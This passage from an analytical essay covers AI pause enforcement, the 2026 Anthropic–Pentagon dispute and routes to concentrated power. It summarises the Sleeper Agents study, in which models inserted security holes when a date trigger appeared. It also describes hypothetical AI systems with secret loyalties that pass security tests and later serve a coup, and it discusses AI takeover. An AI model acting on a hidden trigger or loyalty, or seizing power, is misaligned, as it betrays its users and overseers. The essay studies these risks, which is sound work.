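The second premise depends on how hard it is to hide the training of a powerful model. Andreessen compares AI to air because anyone can learn to build it from free courses and software. That is true of small models, but the largest ones need buildings like Colossus 1 in Memphis. IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* (2026) reports that Colossus 1 holds over 220,000 Nvidia chips and provides more than 300 megawatts of computing capacity. That is roughly the average power consumption of 250,000 American homes. Inspectors could find such a building without reading private messages.

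They would then have to find out what the chips were doing, and several researchers have proposed ways to check this without seeing the content. Yonadav Shavit's 2023 paper "What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?" describes one that works roughly as follows:

1. From time to time, each chip stores a fingerprint of the model it is working on. The fingerprint is a short code that changes if the model changes, but nobody can reconstruct the model from it.
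2. The owner keeps a record of each training run.
3. Inspectors choose some chips at random and collect their fingerprints.
4. The owner reruns short stretches of the recorded training on a computer that both sides trust. If the results match the fingerprints, the inspectors know that the record is genuine, and can tell from it how large the training run was.

Inspectors would not need to make many random checks. If a forbidden training run occupied one chip in every hundred, inspectors who examined 300 would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one. They would learn how much training had taken place, but not what was in the data or what any user had asked. Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, have suggested an even less intrusive method, in which chips would be unable to connect to any outside a small fixed group. Such chips could run a hospital's chatbot but could not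 be combined in the tens of thousands needed to train a leading model.

These proposals show that enforcement doesn't always require governments to read what people write, but they don't show that this kind of enforcement would work. Companies have already installed millions of chips without these features, owners might tamper with new ones, and no treaty has used the scheme.

A bigger difficulty is that a pause becomes harder to enforce over time, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computing. If the number of chips needed halved every year, a model that takes 100,000 chips today would take about 100 in ten years, few enough to fit in a back office. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore propose a very low limit, under which anyone with more than about eight of the best chips of 2024 would have to accept international monitoring. They would also outlaw publishing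 this research. Inspectors can enforce a pause of a few years by counting chips in large buildings, but a pause of several decades would also require stopping people from having and sharing certain ideas, so the accelerationist argument is much stronger against the longer pause.

### Who would hold the lever

Buterin's version of the third premise is the most careful, partly because he takes the danger of AI seriously. In 2024 he put the chance of a catastrophe such as extinction at 8% or 9%. He told Rob Wiblin in an 80,000 Hours interview that a pause would probably need a good deal of what people would call global government. That government would have to be strong, because a model just short of the banned level might be worth trillions of dollars to a company or let a country take over the world. But he warned that "once that lever exists", people will try to seize it for purposes they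 already had. A body set up to ban superintelligence might go on to ban genetic engineering for higher intelligence, a technology Buterin favours, and eventually enforce an end to economic growth.

Wiblin replied that everyone in the debate would at least consider that a bad result, which is true but would not comfort the people living under it.

A better reply is that the International Atomic Energy Agency has inspected nuclear plants for decades without seizing power. But the agency is harmless partly because it is weak. It could not stop North Korea, which expelled its inspectors in 2002 and tested a bomb in 2006. An agency that could have stopped North Korea would have been worth capturing, which is the problem Buterin describes.

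Buterin's interview raises an equally serious problem for accelerationists. He described how the Russian government lets a protest go ahead, identifies the people in it with cameras and facial recognition, and sends police to their homes days or months later. AI makes this easier. He thinks that both carrying on as now and nationalising AI could lead to a totalitarian state, so accelerationists can't justify speed just by showing that a pause might end in tyranny. They have to compare that danger with the danger of carrying on. Buterin has since proposed his own hardware pause, which tries to avoid both dangers.

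Wiblin suspected that an older disagreement about authority underlies the public argument about rogue AI. He thought he trusted governments fairly easily because he grew up in Australia in the 1990s and 2000s, with nice parents and a nice school. Buterin, who is from Russia, added that distrust of authority isn't peculiar to Americans, since most people would object if the government of a randomly chosen major power took over everything.

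If Wiblin is right, accelerationists should be the first to object when a government tries to take control of an AI company. The American government tried to do this in 2026.

### Anthropic and the Department of War

Anthropic agreed during the Biden administration to supply its model, Claude, for classified work, and the Trump administration expanded the arrangement in July 2025 with a $200 million contract. The terms barred the government from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or to control fully autonomous weapons, which find and kill targets without a human taking part. Trump's officials reviewed and accepted these terms, according to Dean Ball, who worked in the administration at the time but not on the deal. He describes the history in *Clawed*, an essay in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional.

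Within months, the Department of War (the administration's name for the Department of Defense) wanted the exceptions removed. Peacock (2026), in *Pete Hegseth declares Anthropic a supply-chain risk*, quotes Secretary of War Pete Hegseth demanding unrestricted access to Claude for "every LAWFUL purpose". Ball reports two practical worries behind the demand. Anthropic might withdraw Claude during an operation, and its terms might bind the department indirectly through other contractors whose products rely on Claude.

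A phone call in December seems to have increased the first worry. A senior official asked Dario Amodei what would happen if a nuclear missile were 90 seconds away, only Claude could trigger a response, and its safeguards got in the way. According to a Bloomberg report that Read quotes, another official said the Pentagon understood Amodei's answer to be "Call me." That answer would be alarming with 90 seconds left, though the scenario also assumes that the United States had made its defences depend entirely on Claude, which would be alarming in itself.

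Anthropic could not accept "lawful" as the limit, because the law permits some things that the company regards as mass surveillance. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that in the last hours of the talks, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, suggested that the company allow analysis of some bulk data on Americans. In Astral Codex Ten's *The Pentagon Threatens Anthropic*, Scott Alexander also doubted that this department would obey the law. The company's objection on weapons was narrower. According to Ball, it does not oppose autonomous weapons in general but thinks today's models are too unreliable to decide whom to kill.

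On Tuesday 24 February 2026, Hegseth gave Amodei until 5:01 pm on Friday. Wildeford writes in *The Pentagon's War on Anthropic* that if Anthropic held out, the government would cancel the contract and might also take one of two further steps. It might declare the company a "supply chain risk", a label it had previously kept for businesses tied to foreign adversaries, or use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence. Using the Act would have been a clear case of commandeering. It is unclear whether the Act can compel a company to produce an AI model, and Zvi Mowshowitz, citing a primer from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology in *AI #157*, finds the language ambiguous. The two threats are also an odd combination, since the government would be calling Claude both essential and too risky to use.

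Amodei refused on Thursday. On Friday Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months to phase it out, and Hegseth announced the supply chain designation. Hegseth said that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. Taken literally, this would have cut the company off from chips and cloud computing. The formal letter that arrived on 4 March was much narrower. Amodei said in a statement that it covered only the use of Claude in work on the department's own contracts.

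The government never used the Defense Production Act, so it did not take Anthropic's models. It punished the company for refusing to supply them on the government's terms, which could lead the next company to accept such terms. On the evening of the announcement, the department signed a deal with OpenAI. Altman had told his staff that he would ask for the same two exceptions, and Mowshowitz argues that the deal contained them in principle. If so, the department objected more to Anthropic than to the exceptions.

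### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth had made the designation under two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge it in two separate courts. It won one case and lost the other.

Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled on 27 August that the first designation was unlawful. The law behind it, section 3252 of Title 10, concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage military systems. She also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for speaking out. Popular AI's *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (2026) explains that the order left the military free to drop Claude and choose another supplier, but not to turn a contract dispute into a campaign against the company's other business.

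The other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA), covers sabotage or manipulation by "any person". On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld that designation by two votes to one. The majority decided that the government didn't have to show bad intent, only that Anthropic trained the model and could influence its behaviour. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the evidence that persuaded the judges was that Claude had refused to answer researchers at one agency and that Anthropic had said a possible operation would break its terms. The dissenting judge thought that this law required malice too.

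The courts also disagreed about the motive. Lin found that the government wanted to make an example of Anthropic, while the appeals court found that the government had acted because the company rejected a contract term. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* describes a brief of 20 October in which seventeen former officials supported Anthropic's account. The officials pointed out that Hegseth announced the designation four days before making the formal determination that was supposed to justify it.

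The appeals court's reasoning could apply well beyond this case. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) asks whether a cloud company would become a supply chain risk by warning that it will cut off service if the government doesn't pay its bills. Every company that trains a model influences what the model will refuse to do, so the ruling gives the government a possible case against any of them.

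Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the court would probably agree to a rehearing, because it had reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018. On the same day, Michael repeated on television that Anthropic was "definitely" a supply chain risk. According to Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), he complained that the company forbids weapons development and battlefield management. These restrictions are far broader than the two Anthropic acknowledges, and Amodei has said that he is proud of Claude's use in planning military operations.

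### Which accelerationists objected

Dean Ball was the most prominent accelerationist to take Anthropic's side. According to the Hoover Institution, he was the main staff author of Trump's AI Action Plan. In his essay *2023*, he calls techno-optimism a duty owed to past and future generations. He also writes that he is not a "doomer" because he doubts that a superintelligence could do anything it liked simply by being superintelligent.

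He doesn't think Anthropic was entirely right. In *Clawed* he says that private companies probably shouldn't set military policy through contracts, and that the military probably shouldn't agree to it. But the government had agreed, and if it regretted that, it could have cancelled the contract and told other contractors to avoid similar terms. Instead, he argues, it attacked private property. He sees no difference in principle between this and a hypothetical case in which the military demands everyone's search history from Google and threatens to blacklist the company if it refuses.

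Elon Musk took the opposite side. In the week of the ultimatum, his company xAI agreed to supply its model, Grok, on the terms that Anthropic had rejected, and he wrote that Grok had to win "or we will be ruled by an insufferably woke and sanctimonious AI". Read believes that Musk and others in the tech right also privately pressed the Pentagon to punish Anthropic. The evidence for this is thin. An executive at Palantir, a data company that works for the military, had told the Pentagon that Anthropic was asking about Claude's role in the capture of Venezuela's president, and a speech by Hegseth had sounded rather like Musk. xAI and Palantir did have a commercial reason to want Anthropic out of the way.

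But Musk soon had commercial ties to Anthropic. In May, Anthropic announced that it would rent all of Colossus 1 from SpaceX, which by then owned xAI. The agreements now allow for up to $120.5 billion of spending, though either side can cancel them from early 2027. Because SpaceX is a large military contractor, the ban Hegseth first announced would have prevented it from signing them.

It is harder to say who kept quiet. Read's article mentions no statement from Andreessen, Verdon or Sacks, but he wrote it within hours of the announcement. The only person he names from Andreessen's firm is Katherine Boyle, a partner who argued with Scott Alexander online. Alexander attributed any silence among American companies to fear that they would be next. Even Anthropic's investors, who had more at stake than most, were divided, according to *Anthropic's investors are not on the same page in Pentagon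 fight* (Oreskovic, 2026).

Wiblin's suspicion therefore explains only some of what happened. Ball fears the state and acted on that fear. Musk has warned about censorship for years but sided with a government that was punishing a competitor, either out of conviction or for the contract. Mowshowitz noticed that some people who had called modest safety rules a threat to freedom now defended the government's claim to a company's property.

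Critics accused safety advocates of the opposite inconsistency, saying they had asked for government control of AI for years but objected as soon as a government tried to exercise some. In a later broadcast, Wiblin rejects this and two other charges of hypocrisy. Distinguishing between the four powers makes the charge fairly simple to answer. Most safety advocates had asked the state to restrain AI companies through licensing or monitoring, whereas Hegseth was trying to make a company remove restraints.

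The critics have a better argument than hypocrisy, which is that Anthropic's own warnings support the case for state control. Takshashila Institution's *The Non-Proliferation Trap* (2026) observes that Anthropic helped persuade people that advanced AI is too powerful to spread freely, and that the government then used the same logic to argue that a private company shouldn't control it. In November, a think tank aligned with Trump used the company's statements about the dangers of its technology in a brief to the appeals court, covered in Foretek's *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight* (2026). The economics writer Noah Smith called Hegseth a thug but still thought that no state could let a private company own something as powerful as Anthropic expects to build.

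Mowshowitz replies that Hegseth doesn't believe AI will become that powerful, and that if it will, nobody should build it yet. This reply works better against Hegseth than against Smith, because as long as companies keep building such systems, anyone who says they resemble nuclear weapons should expect a government to want them.

Ball and Mowshowitz agree that lawmakers should set the limits. Mowshowitz thinks Congress should write the rules for autonomous weapons, and Ball says that passing a law is the proper way to restrict surveillance or weapons. Ball adds that passing laws has become "increasingly a joke" in America, which is why Anthropic put its limits in a contract.

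## Concentrated power: who is expected to seize it

Anthropic's fight with the Pentagon alarmed people in both camps, but they disagreed about whether to fear the government or the company. Dean Ball saw a government attacking a company's property, while Noah Smith saw a company that expected to own something as powerful as a state. Both worried about concentrated power, meaning that a few people would control AI, and through it other people, with nobody else able to check them.

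Two neighbours who fear crime may be thinking of burglary and fraud, and no lock will satisfy them both. People who fear concentrated power usually have one of five routes in mind:

1. Large companies shape the rules so that smaller rivals can't afford to comply. Andreessen and Vance raise this most often.
2. A government takes control of all advanced AI. Buterin and Ball fear this, and Hegseth's ultimatum made many safety advocates fear it too.
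3. A ruler or the head of a company replaces the people he depends on with AI systems loyal to him. Researchers on the safety side have worked this out in most detail.
4. AI systems take power themselves, which Yudkowsky expects and Häggström thinks it would be foolish to ignore.
5. Nobody seizes anything, but companies and governments stop needing people and gradually stop listening to them. This warning also comes mainly from safety researchers.

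Accelerationists talk mostly about captured regulators and overbearing governments, which existed long before AI. The other three routes depend on machines that can do what people do now, so someone who expects AI to be a technology like electricity has little reason to worry about those routes.

Safety advocates have also begun to worry about capture. In October 2026, somebody leaked a draft AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Mowshowitz, in *AI #191*, described it as similar to the FRONTIER Act but weaker, and still found the episode troubling after Amodei had explained it. His complaint was that a large company wanted rules too weak for itself, while Andreessen suspects large AI companies of wanting rules too strict for their rivals. Both are objections to capture, but they would lead the two critics to amend the bill in opposite directions.

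### Replacing the people who can refuse

Anyone who wants to seize a country has always needed help. In August 1991, when Soviet hardliners tried to take power from Mikhail Gorbachev, an elite unit declined to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), ask what happens when machines can do the work of the soldiers and officials who might refuse. They describe three ways in which a small group, or even one person, could take over an established democracy:

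- A head of state or a general openly replaces human staff with AI systems that obey only him.
- The head of an AI company builds systems with a secret loyalty. An army buys them, they pass its security tests, and they later act for the person who trained them.
- A few people keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them for strategy, hacking, persuasion and weapons design until nobody can stop them.

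Experiments provide some support for part of the second scenario. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security holes when it gave 2024. Ordinary safety training did not reliably remove this behavior. This shows that a hidden trigger can survive such training, but reacting to a date is far simpler than plotting for years on one man's behalf.

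An obedient robot army would require hardware that nobody has yet. The economics blogger Nicholas Decker, arguing that a self-interested AI wouldn't kill everyone, points out that we are nowhere near having enough robots to run the world without people. A would-be dictator faces the same shortage, but he could manage with far fewer robots because he would only have to hold a capital city.

Alignment in Jezos's sense, meaning AI that works for the people who use it, offers no protection against a coup, because the coup leader's robots would work for the coup leader. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar therefore want AI companies to forbid the use of AI for coups and enforce the ban, and auditors to look for secret loyalties. They also want several parties to have access to the most capable systems, and governments to buy AI for critical work from several independent suppliers. An accelerationist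 who dislikes monopolies could support buying from several suppliers without believing anything else in the paper.

### Losing influence without a coup

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and five colleagues, including David Krueger, who testified in Canada, describes a slower process. The paper argues that people have influence over large institutions partly because those institutions need them. A company that mistreats its workers may lose them. A government needs citizens to pay taxes, staff its offices and fight its wars, so it has a reason, apart from elections, to keep them healthy, educated and reasonably content.

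AI could weaken governments' dependence on their citizens without rebelling or deceiving anyone, through a series of individually sensible decisions. A company might replace its accountants with AI because a competitor already has. As more companies do this, the government collects more of its revenue from firms that employ hardly anyone. Those firms have more money for lobbying, and the public has less bargaining power. "Gradual Disempowerment" compares this to states that live on oil revenue and can neglect their citizens. People might still vote, but politicians would have fewer reasons to respect the result.

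One objection is that pensioners in rich countries no longer work, yet politicians are afraid to upset them. Voting and owning property can evidently protect people whose labour nobody needs. But pensioners live in states that still depend on other people's labour, and nobody has seen how secure pensions would be if the treasury, the police and the army could run without humans.

Verdon's doctrine is close to an endorsement of this future, since he wants nobody to steer civilisation. Kulveit and colleagues fear that ordinary people will lose the little influence they have over its direction.

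Others worry that people will give up control deliberately. By late November 2026 the safety camp was arguing about "handoverism", the idea of building superintelligence and then letting it run things. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196* that critics were accusing Anthropic of planning this and that Amodei had answered them at length. Mowshowitz himself thinks the company has no plan. A week later, in *AI #197*, he noted that many people had said they opposed a handover, but that every known alternative looks worse in some way once superintelligence exists. He thinks it would be "kind of insane" to keep trying to build superintelligence without an answer.

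Wei Dai, a longtime contributor to LessWrong, suggests in *Wei Dai's Shortform* that the nature of AGI, or of the economy after it, may favour concentrated power and "defy any good solutions". He thinks at least one problem of this kind will likely remain unsolved without a pause lasting decades. Buterin shares the worry about concentrated power but reaches the opposite conclusion, because he fears that a pause would itself create a dangerous concentration of power.

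### When a small lead becomes a large one

Some of these routes require one company or country to get far ahead of the rest. Buterin gives a simple mathematical argument that this could happen even if the leader starts only slightly ahead.

Suppose one competitor starts with a capability, x, of 1 and its rival starts at 0.8. If both grow exponentially at the same rate, so that dx/dt = x, then x(t) = x₀eᵗ. Both multiply by the same factor in any period, so the leader stays 1.25 times as capable as its rival.

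Now suppose that capability also raises the rate of growth, because better AI does better research into AI. The simplest version is dx/dt = x², under which a competitor that is twice as capable also grows twice as fast in percentage terms. Dividing by x² and integrating gives

x(t) = x₀ / (1 − x₀t).

At t = 0.9 the leader has reached 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10. The rival has reached 0.8 / (1 − 0.72), or about 2.86, so the leader is now 3.5 times as capable.

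| Time | Exponential: leader and rival | Ratio | x² growth: leader and rival | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 and 0.8 | 1.25 | 1 and 0.8 | 1.25 |
| 0.5 | 1.65 and 1.32 | 1.25 | 2 and 1.33 | 1.5 |
| 0.9 | 2.46 and 1.97 | 1.25 | 10 and 2.86 | 3.5 |
| 0.99 | 2.69 and 2.15 | 1.25 | 100 and 3.85 | 26 |

The rival made no mistakes and followed the same law as the leader from a slightly lower starting point. Under x² growth, it reaches every level exactly 0.25 time units after the leader. A newspaper could truthfully report for years that one country was six months behind another while the practical meaning of six months changed completely.

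In the model, the leader also becomes infinitely capable at t = 1, which is impossible. At best, the model describes growth before something runs out, such as chips, electricity or time for experiments. If those shortages slow the leader first, the rival can close the gap. If both instead grew steadily by one unit per period, they would stand at 11 and 10.8 after ten periods, and the lead would hardly matter.

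It also leaves out copying. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* compares Chinese companies to a cyclist riding in another's slipstream. They can train on the outputs of American models (distillation), adopt methods that Americans have already shown to work, buy similar training data for less, read blog posts or steal secrets. The article estimates that China is six or seven months behind and would be 13 or 14 months behind without this help.

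Copying on that scale would slow the divergence but not stop it. If it cut the rival's delay in the x² model from 0.25 to 0.125, the rival's capability would be 4.4 instead of 2.86 when the leader's reached 10. The leader would still be more than twice as capable. To hold the ratio between them steady, the rival would have to copy faster and faster, or steal the leader's latest model.

We can't tell from recent measurements which kind of growth we are in. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that a gap of three to six months could widen to about nine. But it attributes this to tighter American controls on chips and better defences against distillation, so a wider gap would be stronger evidence of the effects of policy than of x² growth. Sacks's observation that leading companies keep overtaking one another is evidence against runaway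 growth so far. It is less reassuring about the future, because under x² growth the leader's advantage grows slowly at first, rising only from 1.25 to 1.5 by halfway to the point where the model breaks down.

### More developers or more checks

One remedy is to have many developers and to let some of them publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone with suitable computers can then run the model, and its maker can't take it back. Naam (2026), in *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer*, calls concentration of power the greatest risk. Ramez Naam, a technologist and novelist who grew up with family stories of life under an Egyptian dictatorship, thinks that several competing companies with closed models are much safer than a single laboratory, and that open weights add further protection. Defenders could use open models to secure their own websites, and people could use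 their AIs to check one another's.

Many safety advocates prefer to put checks on the few companies at the frontier, such as the disclosure, whistleblower protection and independent audits in the Asterisk statement. These checks suit the threat of a secret loyalty. Outsiders may never detect one, but the engineer who trained it into the model would know about it and might report it if the law protected her.

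Accelerationists see checks like these as a first step toward concentrated power. Auditors need the power to demand access, regulators need the power to act on what auditors find, and both powers will attract people who want to use them for other purposes. Large companies can also afford compliance more easily than small ones. Naam complains that the proposed solutions are "themselves a risk factor for totalitarianism or concentration of power". The objection is weakest against whistleblower protection, because it gives officials no control over any model.

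This objection is stronger against the rules that an enforced global pause would need. Scott Alexander defends a set of them in Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. Chip factories, their customers and data centres would register with the government and accept inspections. Companies that train AI would publish the size of their training runs and prove that they were running the code they claimed to be running. Eventually, software in the chips would let either the United States or China halt the chips' work at any time. Alexander compares this to American regulation of Xanax, whose makers and pharmacies also have to register and keep records. A month's supply still costs $14. He guesses that the rules would raise chip prices by a few per cent.

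The comparison works well for the paperwork but less well for the switch, because nobody could halt another country's economy by controlling the supply of Xanax. If two rivals hold the switch, neither can quietly carry on alone, as Alexander intends, but a hospital in Brazil would depend on the goodwill of both.

Safety advocates worry about open weights for equally serious reasons. If a published model turns out to be good at designing viruses, nobody can recall it. Competition also discourages caution, because a company that delays a model for three months of testing may lose customers to one that doesn't. The same pressure speeds up the gradual loss of human influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe, since every company has to automate as fast as its rivals.

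Open weights also give everyone access to the same model without giving them equal power, because those with more chips can run more copies. Suppose that running one copy takes eight chips. A small firm with eight chips can run one copy, while the owner of Colossus 1, which has 220,000 chips, can run 27,500.

Naam says he would reconsider if he "really believed" that an AI model could by itself pose a material risk of extinction. His disagreement with most safety advocates is therefore less about power than about whether AI can escape human control. Spreading AI among many owners lets them restrain one another as long as it can't escape, but if it can, every additional developer creates another chance for an AI to escape.

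### Alexander's case against stopping alone

In autumn 2026, safety advocates began to argue about whether some concentration of power might be useful. Alexander had noticed more and more people telling safety-minded staff to leave the AI companies. "You don't get to be serious about safety and work at Anthropic," says Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, in an interview published by Shapira, in *Let's CALL OUT the AI Doom “Enablers” Joining OpenAI & Anthropic*.

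Alexander answered this kind of demand, which he calls "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness" (SURA), in his post *Against SURA*. By his definition, SURA requires companies that take alignment seriously to stop building advanced AI whether or not their competitors do. Under SURA, their employees should quit, even if they work on safety or think their company is better than its rivals. A country that takes alignment seriously should also restrict AI unilaterally, even if it expects China to keep racing.

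He isn't defending the race as such. His first choice, which he calls Plan A, is a pause that everyone agrees to, governments included. His second is a pause among the companies that care most about alignment. His argument for keeping those companies in business runs roughly as follows:

1. A global pause would be best, but it probably won't happen.
2. Many of the futures in which humanity survives are therefore ones in which the companies kept racing. He calls this Plan C.
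3. In those futures it helps if the leading company cares about alignment, employs people who understand it, and is far enough ahead to spend time on it.
4. If careful people quit and careful companies stop, others will take the lead.
5. People should therefore campaign for a pause without wrecking the fallback.

In the version of Plan C that Alexander hopes for, the careful companies stay ahead until AI is about to become dangerously superintelligent. They then stop making it more capable, work on making it safe, and release it only when a less careful competitor is about to catch up.

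How convincing this is depends on how much safer a careful leader makes the race. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a global pause has a 20% chance of happening and would give humanity a 95% chance of survival. Without a pause, the chance of survival is 80% if careful companies lead and 50% if careless ones do. The overall chance of survival is then 83%. If all the careful companies stopped while the careless ones continued, the chance of a global pause would have to rise from 20% to about 73% to keep survival at 83%. But if survival were only 55% likely with careful companies in the lead, a rise to about 29% would be enough to make up for their stopping. Someone who thinks Anthropic is only slightly safer than careless companies would therefore see little risk in asking it to stop.

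Alexander puts the overall chance of catastrophe at 25% and thinks a really good version of Plan C would work at least 90% of the time. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, found this "extremely wild". In an exchange that Mowshowitz quotes, Habryka objected to betting everything on one side solving alignment alone with a lead of six to twelve months and then deciding the future for everyone else.

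### Mowshowitz and the margin

Mowshowitz replied on 2 November. He agrees that a global pause may well fail and that humanity needs a fallback, which he calls Alexander's strongest point. He also accepts that the fallback would suffer if every careful person and company stopped at once, but he argues that nobody is deciding for all of them. One researcher who resigns and explains why does little damage to her company's lead, and she may persuade the public or her former colleagues to take the danger more seriously. He expects a reasonable number of such resignations to improve the odds of a pause and even of Plan C.

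That seems right for the first few resignations, but it becomes less reliable as more people follow the advice. When the hundredth safety researcher leaves, the company may notice more than the public does.

Mowshowitz's moral objection doesn't depend on the odds. He was appalled that Alexander had compared working on frontier AI with using it, because paying for a chatbot contributes very little to building the next one. He regards the argument for staying as a form of "if I don't do the evil thing, someone else will", which would excuse almost anything. He allows that the benefits might sometimes justify it anyway, but thinks anyone who does it should admit what they are doing.

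He is also less confident than Alexander that Plan C can work. The plan relies on a series of temporary fixes holding long enough for AI to take over alignment research, and he thinks the companies are currently too careless to manage that. Even if they did, nobody has a good plan for what to do with an aligned superintelligence.

### Buterin's comparison with nationalist racing

The next reply came from Buterin, who is hard to place in either camp. He has admired Alexander since he was a teenager and claims only "medium confidence" in his own views. *Contra Scott on SURA* (Buterin, 2026), published on 28 November, compares Alexander's plan with a post by an American technology entrepreneur who wants the United States to dominate AI. Buterin calls the entrepreneur's tone domineering and Alexander's thoughtful, but he considers their plans "basically the exact same thing" in practice, because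 both writers tell people who trust their own motives to build a dangerous technology before anyone worse can.

Buterin uses Alexander's own earlier writing to argue against him. In "Guided by the Beauty of Our Weapons", Alexander praised logical debate because it works better for people who are right, whereas violence works equally well for anyone. Buterin thinks a race for superintelligence is like violence in this respect, since being ahead doesn't make a person right. He also thinks AI circles in the San Francisco Bay Area have stopped looking for rules most of the world could accept and started looking for a small group to trust.

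The plans differ on paper, because Alexander's leader stops near the end to work on safety and a nationalist might not. Until then the two behave identically, so China's government cannot know which it is watching and has the same reason to race against either. The difference depends entirely on a few people keeping a promise when they have more power than anyone has had before, with investors and perhaps a president urging them on. Those people would also have the kind of exclusive access that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar warn could lead to a coup.

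The growth model weakens Plan C in another way. A company's lead helps with safety only by giving it time to be careful. Under x² growth, the leader stays the same amount of time ahead of its rival while the gap in capability widens rapidly, so racing harder would make the leader more powerful without giving it more time. It could gain time by keeping its best models secret so that nobody could copy them. On ChinaTalk's estimates, that might roughly double the American lead over China, but it would also end the copying that helps keep power spread out.

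The same article counts against Alexander's warning about countries that stop alone. It concludes that if the United States slowed down, Chinese companies would have fewer new American models to learn from and would slow down as well, so America would probably keep its lead. But this argument is for slowing down, and SURA asks for a stop. The argument is also less reassuring for a careful company whose closest rivals are American.

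### Surrender or a second militia

Alexander replied to Buterin that he had repeatedly said he would prefer an agreement. He rejects the idea that the better side should surrender when an agreement fails. *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Ben Pace, 2026) quotes his analogies. Alexander thinks America's two main parties both lie constantly, but he votes for the Democrats as the lesser evil. He hates war but wouldn't ask Ukrainians to desert. He would like all countries to give up nuclear weapons together but wouldn't ask one to do so while its enemies kept theirs.

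Pace proposes a different comparison. In it, drug cartels are arming to overthrow the Mexican government, and a group of citizens starts arming too. The citizens plan to overthrow the government first, arrest the cartels and then restore democracy. Pace asks whether the government, if it stops the cartels, should reward the citizens or arrest them as well.

Most people would arrest them, but the story includes a government strong enough to stop both. Alexander already supports that as his Plan A. SURA tells the citizens to disarm while the cartels are still marching on the capital. Pace's story does show, as Alexander's do not, that a Ukrainian soldier defends people who want him to. The public never asked Anthropic or OpenAI to build superintelligence on its behalf, and a careful company that wins the race by accident may kill as many people as a careless one.

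Alexander also has support from Decker, who worries much less about extinction. *Three Points About AI Safety* (Decker, 2026) argues that precautions cost money, so companies can afford them only if they have a lead over their competitors and "some degree of market power". Decker thinks competition makes companies reckless, which is close to the opposite of Naam's position. Mechanize, a startup that wants to automate all work, sponsored the post, though Decker promises that his views are independent.

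Decker adds that AI has no realistic path to killing everyone for at least three years, so pausing now would waste the careful companies' lead. Ten days later, Mowshowitz reported in *AI #194* that several people had moved their forecasts earlier because of a study of how fast AI was speeding up AI research. Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, now saw a "material risk of AI takeover in the next 6-12 months". If Christiano is right, the point at which Alexander's careful companies are supposed to stop may already be close, and they have little time left to extend their lead.

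Those who oppose Alexander disagree about what to do instead. EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026) reports that Buterin wants wider access to open-weight AI, more investment in defence, and model weights split between different holders. Mowshowitz wants to stop companies from copying American models, and warns that some abilities AI will soon gain could be terrifying unless closed American models have a large lead.

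## Defensive accelerationism: the argument and the objections

Buterin's position in that dispute comes from d/acc, the programme he has been developing since 2023. D/acc is mainly about which technologies should come first, whereas accelerationists and AI safety advocates mostly argue about how fast technology should move.

Bostrom had raised the same issue two decades earlier in *Existential Risks* (2002). He argued that governments probably can't stop people from developing a technology with large commercial potential, but can affect how quickly it arrives and perhaps what arrives before it. He proposed "differential technological development", or slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the dangers of other technologies. For example, he wanted vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear and sensors to come before new biological weapons.

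Bostrom's version was much friendlier to central power than Buterin's is. He listed surveillance among the technologies worth pursuing vigorously, because it would make regulations easier to enforce. He also imagined that somebody had learned to build tiny self-copying machines that could destroy the biosphere and were much easier to build than to defend against. In that case, he thought other countries would have to use force against a country that refused controls if persuasion failed, even if it had attacked nobody. He wanted superintelligence early because it could help with the other dangers.

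In *My techno-optimism*, Buterin (2023) kept the idea of choosing the order in which technologies are developed but dropped the enthusiasm for surveillance. He published the 10,000-word essay (Fortune, 2023) on 27 November, six weeks after Andreessen's manifesto and ten days after OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman. Buterin illustrated three views of the future with a person on a road. In the accelerationist's view, a bear is chasing the person towards a bright castle, so the only sensible thing to do is run. In the pessimist's view, there is no bear and the castle ahead is dark. In Buterin's own view, the bear is there and the road forks, with one branch leading to a bright castle and the other to a dark one.

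In the 80,000 Hours interview, Rob Wiblin told Buterin that the essay might be the only one that both Andreessen and an account called AI Notkilleveryoneism Memes had ever shared approvingly. Wiblin also put the cynical explanation to him, that everyone liked the essay because it didn't choose a side. Buterin replied that there is more than one choice to make. Someone determined to build still has to decide what to build, and an argument can influence that decision without any change in the law.

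### What the "d" stands for

Buterin gives the letter several meanings:

- Differential: choose among technologies instead of speeding up or slowing down all of them.
- Defensive: prefer the ones that make it easier to protect people than to attack them.
- Decentralised: don't make that protection depend on a central authority, which might abuse its position.
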